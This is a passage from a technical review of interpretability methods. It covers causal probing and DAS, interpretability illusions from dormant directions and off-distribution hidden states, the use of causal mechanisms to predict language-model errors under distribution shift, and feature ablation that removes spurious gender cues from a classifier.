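| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
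| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |

HDMI also ranked first or tied for first in reliability on most of the CausalGym grammar tasks. The exceptions included one task with Llama, where it scored 0.635 and FGSM scored 0.958.

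The CausalGym scores are less informative than the agreement scores. The edits were supposed to leave the type of the most recent preposition unchanged, and on many tasks every method had a selectivity of exactly 1. If all the sentences in a task have the same type of preposition, or none, a probe can give the same reading whatever the edit does. The older methods also depended on probes that were sometimes poor, with accuracies of around 70 percent on some Pythia tasks before Khorasani and colleagues trained the probes on more data.

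A bigger problem is that the change in output HDMI produces is no evidence about which property the model uses. Causal probing changes a property to find out whether the answer follows, whereas HDMI starts from the answer. With enough steps, it will make "open" more probable than "opens" whether the model follows the subject, follows the nearest noun, or guesses. Khorasani and colleagues don't treat the output change as evidence, and they evaluate HDMI only with validation probes.

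Pushing the state towards "open" also makes those probes read the subject as plural. Near the output, this could easily happen because the probes get the subject's number from the verb the model is about to choose. The result is still somewhat diagnostic, because in a model that follows the nearest noun, the same push should change the reading for "keys" more than the reading for "boy", giving low completeness and low selectivity. High scores therefore suggest that the verb choice is tied to the subject's number, but not that the number causes the choice.

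HDMI also can't make the environmental edits that a competence score needs. Changing "keys" to "key", for example, has no distinct target word, because the correct verb is "opens" in both cases.

### Effects that the model doesn't normally produce

Methods such as DAS learn directions that produce a desired output. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying a single direction from one hidden state to another can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't use that direction for the task.

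The trick needs two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, which means that it differs between two inputs but no later part of the model reads it. The other is dormant, which means that later parts would respond to it but it has the same value for both inputs. A search for an effective direction can combine them:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Suppose a state has just these two numbers, (1, 0) for sentence A and (−1, 0) for sentence B, and only the second number affects the output.

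| Copied from A into B | Resulting state | Effect on the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | none |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | none |
| The component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The component along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Copying the whole state doesn't change the output, because the two states differ only in a number the model doesn't use. Copying only the component along (1, 1) turns that difference into a change in the dormant number, which affects the output. An experimenter who saw only the third row would conclude that this direction represents the difference between the sentences and that the model uses it.

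Makelov and colleagues found such a direction on the giver-and-receiver task that *Circuit Condensation* also used. DAS located it in a part of the network that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They found the same pattern in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can successfully edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that both directions are real parts of the mechanism and happen to cancel out, because their results suggest that directions of this kind exist in nearly every such layer between two components that communicate. Wu and colleagues dispute the idea of a dormant pathway, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). Makelov and colleagues don't reject directional edits in general. In the same task, they used DAS to find a direction elsewhere in the network that did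 carry the information, and confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model computes the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a test that doesn't require settling the dispute. If an experimenter splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. In the example, the effects of 1 and −1 add up to 0. A part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, so a very large effect doesn't prove that a direction isolates a property well.

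Learned directions often exceed this limit. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, copying the whole final state changed the answer exactly as much as changing the input did, but copying one direction found by DAS changed it three times as much. DAS normally trains on a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They observed this in fourteen models. On CausalGym, where DAS had by far the largest effects, its score was typically two to three times that of copying the whole state, so its scores there partly reflect this excess.

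Edits guided by a probe are less exposed to this problem because a dormant direction has the same value for both kinds of input, so the probe can't learn from it. But FGSM also changes numbers that the probe barely uses, and some of these changes may activate a dormant direction.

### Hidden states that no input produces

Editing along a dormant direction is one way to push a hidden state outside its natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues, found that edits often push states outside that range. They tested three popular techniques: adding the difference between two groups' averages, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping parts of states with a version of DAS. In each case, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other.

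Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix that maps a certain direction to zero, movement in that direction can't affect anything later. Others affect the output by a route the model never uses on real inputs. Grant and colleagues built a three-unit network to show this. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' activity is positive. Adding the average difference between A and B to the states for class B gives the following results.

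| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer from B to A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is never active for a real input of either class. In an extended version of the network, the first edit gives A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others where an unedited state would not give C. The edit would seem to work perfectly to an experimenter who tested only the contexts where it gives A.

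Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS for moving edited states too far from the average of natural states that have the values the edit is supposed to produce. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to the natural range without making the interchanges less accurate. In experiments with artificial data, alignments that stayed closer to natural states also worked better on classes left out of training.

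The penalty reduces the risk but can't remove it, because an average of natural states is not always a natural state. In the small network, the average of the two A states activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that shortening the distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. For causal probing, it would help to report how far each edit moves the state compared with the distance between the states real sentences produce, and to repeat the edit in varied contexts.

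### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Unusual hidden states also help explain why a very flexible search can confirm almost any causal model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues (2025), a nonlinear search gave perfect interchange accuracy for two different algorithms in the same network. As Grant and colleagues summarise it, the paper concludes that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear alignment can match any causal model to a neural network.

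Suppose a network decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), where each letter is 0 or 1, by comparing w with x and y with z, then checking whether the two results agree. Comparing w with y and x with z would always give the same final answer, but the network doesn't do this. If its hidden state still weakly encodes all four inputs, though, a flexible alignment can compute from it whether w equals y and treat the result as a variable.

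The experimenter then copies a new value of this variable from another input. The new value contradicts the traces that remain from the original input, so no real input has this combination. Nothing constrained how the combination is mapped, so the alignment can map it to any spare state that makes the network give the desired answer. An alignment that does this for every such combination gets a perfect score for an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

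The usual defence is to search only for linear alignments. This exposed the wrong algorithm in that experiment, but it isn't a guarantee. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Sutter and colleagues' observation that a linear alignment can score higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the alignment has learned part of the task. A linear alignment would also miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly, as BERT may do with grammatical number in its early layers.

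Even a nonlinear probe has less of this freedom, because it is trained only on labels for the property. It can still learn a correlated feature, as Kumar and colleagues showed, but experimenters can check for this with validation probes and balanced data. If an alignment was trained on the predicted answers, getting those answers on similar inputs is no longer an independent test. A better test would use the alignment on a new task that depends on the same variable but requires different answers.

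## Predicting failures on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who know which internal variables a model uses on familiar inputs may be able to predict when it will fail on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They looked for the variables behind the model's correct answers to ordinary questions. Then they changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding typos, and used the variables to predict which of the new answers would be wrong.

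### Copying a price check into other questions

One of their tasks is to determine whether an item's price is between two limits, such as 5 and 9 dollars. Their causal graph for this task, taken from earlier work, has two intermediate variables. P is true if the price is above the lower limit, and Q is true if it is below the upper limit. The answer is "yes" only if both are true.

Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the part of the hidden state that carries each variable, training only on questions the model had answered correctly. They found P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

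Suppose the model now gets a question with "£" instead of "$". The range is £5 to £9, the item costs £7, and the model answers "yes". To predict whether that answer is right, the first method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and store the part of its hidden state that carries P.
2. Take a verified question, meaning a familiar one that the model answered correctly, and replace its P part with the stored one.
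3. Use the graph to work out what the answer should be after this swap.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the model gives that answer.
5. Repeat this with many verified questions, and do the same for Q.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy for a single new question, which is the share of swaps after which the output follows the graph. Since the model output "yes" for that question, P and Q should both be true for it. The next table gives the graph's answers for four possible swaps.

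| Verified question | P | Q | Copied from the new question | Graph's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $14, item $8 | false | true | P | yes |
| $3 to $6, item $2 | false | true | P | yes |
| $3 to $8, item $12 | true | false | Q | yes |
| $3 to $8, item $12 | true | false | P | no |

If the model gave the graph's answer after three of these swaps, the score would be 0.75. An unfamiliar format may leave the model with a weak or garbled version of P, which wouldn't reliably control its answers to other questions. Using many verified questions averages out the influence of their other content.

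A "no" is harder to interpret than a "yes", because either check could have failed. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the model may skip the second check once a price fails the first. The Q part of the hidden state may then contain nothing useful to copy.

Their second method, value probing, doesn't need the repeated runs. They train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the part of the hidden state that carries it, again using only questions the model got right. For a new question, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A probability of 0.98 for "P is true" means the state clearly encodes one value, while 0.55 means the state is close to the classifier's decision boundary and the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

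Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, whereas an ordinary probe for correctness does. This helps when the model rarely makes mistakes on familiar inputs.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested two shifts for each of five tasks:

- **Prices:** They changed the currency symbol or added typos.
- **Names:** The model must find the name that occurs only once in a sentence about two people. They used the names of Chinese poets, in Chinese, or turned the sentence into a story with a question.
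- **Countries:** The model must name the country a city is in. They translated the prompt into Japanese, or took all the worked examples in it from a single country.
- **Exam questions:** These came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They relabelled the options "Alfa", "Bravo", "Charlie" and "Delta", or added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A".
- **Harry Potter:** The system prompt tells the model to pretend it doesn't know the books, and a user asks which book a passage comes from. They used longer passages or reworded the request.

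The shifts lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. For each test set, Huang and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They measured each method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

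The table gives the results for seven of the ten shifts. The confidence column uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own output, and shows results for the best of four ways of calculating the score. One probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the other reads it where the causal variable is.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
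|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Countries, in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Countries, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
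| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best result on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Part of the improvement comes from choosing the right place to read from. In the first four rows, moving an ordinary probe to the causal variable raised its AUC by 0.06 to 0.20. In the last three rows the move made almost no difference, because the causal variable is already at the last token.

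Confidence did better than counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages. Counterfactual simulation led by 0.033 on the reworded Harry Potter request, but that difference was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. On ordinary exam questions, confidence was slightly ahead, at 0.810 against 0.785. The causal graph for exam questions contains only the position of the chosen option, because questions on algebra and international law have little else in common. The graph can help detect when the model fails to turn its choice into the right letter, but it doesn't describe how the model works out the answer.

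Value probing was much less consistent. Its AUC was 0.777 with the new currency symbol, between 0.65 and 0.69 on the two country shifts, and only 0.611 with Chinese names.

Counterfactual simulation outperformed confidence scores most when the shift lowered the model's accuracy most. In an additional experiment on the country task, Huang and colleagues varied which country the worked examples came from. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 percent, and both the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation had an AUC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the best confidence score's AUC fell to 0.739, but the AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

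Half the answers in each test set were wrong, so these results don't show how many false alarms a user would get. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model was right 96 percent of the time, so 1,000 of its answers would include about 40 wrong ones. A method that flagged 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones would flag 32 wrong answers and 192 right ones, so only one flag in seven would be correct.

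### Mixed results on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to a harder problem. They had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge whether each one was correct, answering only "Yes" or "No". They trained predictors of whether these verdicts were right on programs in Python, C++ or Java, and tested them on programs in another of these languages. The average AUCs were as follows.

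| Model | Method | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss | Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss | Value probing | 0.713 | 0.646 |
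| gpt-oss | Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). Probes on random subspaces of the same size did much worse, so the benefit came from finding the right directions, not just from using fewer. For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly beat the best non-causal one.

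Even the advantage for Qwen3-Coder came mostly from recognising problems whose programs the model judged poorly. When Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained methods had an AUC of about 0.62 after the language changed. So the causal methods were no better than an ordinary probe at telling which verdicts on a given problem to trust.

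Predicting failures was harder still when the kind of programming task changed. Campos and colleagues trained predictors on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, all three trained methods fell slightly below chance, while confidence had an AUC of 0.552. When trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the causal methods reached 0.680 and 0.695, close to the 0.669 for confidence.

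Causal information isn't always necessary for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models to judge whether brackets were balanced, using examples that fitted more than one rule. They could predict from the models' attention patterns, without intervening, how the models would treat unfamiliar examples. This is a toy task, but the result means that a causal method should have to predict better than good observational ones.

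### Strong control, poor prediction

Huang and colleagues found that, on familiar inputs, locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally had a higher AUC for predicting errors, but the relationship disappeared as interchange accuracy approached 100 percent. Some representations in early layers controlled the output very well but predicted errors poorly.

Huang and colleagues think the model computes those variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the price task, for example, a model could always compute P correctly and make all its mistakes on Q. Copying P from a run would then work equally well whether that run's answer was right or wrong, so P would have perfect interchange accuracy and an AUC of 0.5.

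In gpt-oss, Campos and colleagues found that value probing generally predicted errors on new languages better at layers where fewer swaps worked. At layers 11 and 13, 54 to 64 percent of swaps worked and the AUC was 0.56 to 0.68. At layers 17 to 21, more than 90 percent of swaps worked, but the AUC was 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random directions. This may be because the model's answer is already a clear "Yes" or "No" by these later layers, so a wrong verdict transfers as well as a right one. In Qwen3-Coder, however, the layers with an interchange accuracy of 95 percent did predict errors. Researchers therefore have to choose a layer by testing how well it predicts errors on held-out answers.

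### Using the same mechanism is not enough

In a poster about their study, Huang and colleagues state the two assumptions behind their method. The first is that a model that solves a task probably has a systematic way of doing so. The second is that if the model uses the same mechanism on a new input, it will probably get that input right too. The second assumption holds only if the mechanism still gives the correct answer on the new input, which a shortcut may not do.

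Suppose a model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject, and the two nouns always match in number in the familiar sentences. A researcher who uses these sentences to search the model for a variable that represents the subject's number will find one that appears to work perfectly, because copying the nearest noun's number has the same effect.

The model is then given "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and predicts "open". When the researcher copies the supposed subject number from this sentence into the verified sentences, the model's predictions for all of them switch to the plural verb, matching its prediction here. Counterfactual simulation therefore gives this wrong answer a perfect score. The model is still using its earlier mechanism, but that mechanism never matched the task graph.

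The researcher could avoid this by reading the expected value from the text instead. The subject is singular, so the swaps should produce "opens", and they don't. But anyone who can read the value from the text already knows the correct verb and doesn't need to predict whether the model's answer is right. Huang and colleagues allow the expected value to come from either source. In the price task, too, the question determines the answer.

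Their choice of tasks makes this problem less likely. They define distribution shift relative to the task's mechanism, so the rule for finding the answer stays the same when the wording or input values change. On four of the five tasks, the model was at least 90 percent accurate before the shift. The familiar price questions used random numbers between 0 and 20, and few shortcuts would get 96 percent of those right. The results are good evidence that a failing mechanism predicts errors when the original mechanism was mostly correct, but they don't show that the method can detect a shortcut that worked on all the familiar inputs.

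The method can also predict a failure that doesn't happen. Even though the swaps failed, a model might answer an unfamiliar price question correctly by switching to the other valid approach and measuring the distance from the middle of the range.

### Switching off irrelevant features

If a model relies on a shortcut, removing the shortcut should improve the model's accuracy on inputs where the shortcut fails. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this in an extreme case in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier, built on the small model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

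Their method, Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), used sparse autoencoders to split the model's hidden states into features. They found the 67 features that most affected the classifier's output. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged whether the feature was relevant to the profession. They switched off the 55 features judged irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original all-male and all-female data.

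The next table gives accuracies on the balanced test data, in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features switched off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
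| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Without using any labelled examples that separated gender from profession, Marks and colleagues got almost the same accuracy as a classifier trained on balanced data. The person who judged the features in effect sorted them into causal and environmental properties, and this sorting correctly predicted how to improve the classifier under shift. It also mattered that they used features rather than individual neurons. Switching off 55 neurons instead, even with the balanced data to help choose them, gave a worst-group accuracy of only 41.5 percent.

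Later work has mostly repeated this success, though often on the same biographies. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge the features and improved biased classifiers on both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into an automatic test, which also covers Amazon product reviews, with the score

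S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_ablated is its accuracy after the features are turned off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the right signal. For Marks and colleagues' profession accuracies, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. But the automatic version can use information about the spurious property to choose the features. The original method is more useful when nobody knows in advance what the shortcut is.

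*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a faster way to find the relevant features. It reported results on the biographies similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's, using fewer features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) applied a related idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It split the representation into spurious and bias-free parts. A reward model trained only on the bias-free part had much higher worst-case accuracy across several levels of shift than one trained on both parts.

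A person may not always need to judge what is relevant. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for a circuit, the subset of a network's components responsible for a behaviour, and drops components that are included only for some versions of the dataset. In an image classifier, the components it kept for digital watches responded to watch faces, and the ones it dropped mostly responded to hands and wrists or other spurious patterns. These circuits were also more accurate on shifted data than circuits found by the usual method. But this approach wouldn't have helped with the original biographies. Gender predicted profession in every training example, so features for gender would have looked as stable as features for the job.

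### Does a competence score predict robustness?

None of these studies calculated a competence score on familiar inputs and then tested whether it predicted how much accuracy a model would lose on unfamiliar ones. Davies and colleagues compared their scores only with BERT's and RoBERTa's accuracy on the same ordinary sentences, and the correlation was not quite statistically significant. Counterfactual simulation doesn't provide this test, because it ranks one model's answers by trustworthiness and doesn't compare models.

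Two studies use a model's circuits to predict how well it generalises. *Inside-Out* uses them to choose between image models for new, unlabelled data and to monitor a model after deployment. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports three case studies in which the stability of a language model's circuit predicted aspects of its generalisation. But a stable circuit can still implement a shortcut. For example, a model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun might have a very stable circuit.

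A direct test would need many models that are about equally accurate on familiar sentences. Otherwise, a higher competence score might only identify the better models. Researchers would measure how each model responds to interventions on the subject and on the nearest noun, then test it on sentences in which the two nouns differ in number. If the score works as intended, the models that respond most to the nearest noun should lose the most accuracy. They shouldn't necessarily lose more on sentences with typos, because typos don't change whether the nearest noun agrees with the verb. If they lost just as much accuracy on the sentences with typos, the score would probably be measuring general fragility rather than reliance on the wrong noun.
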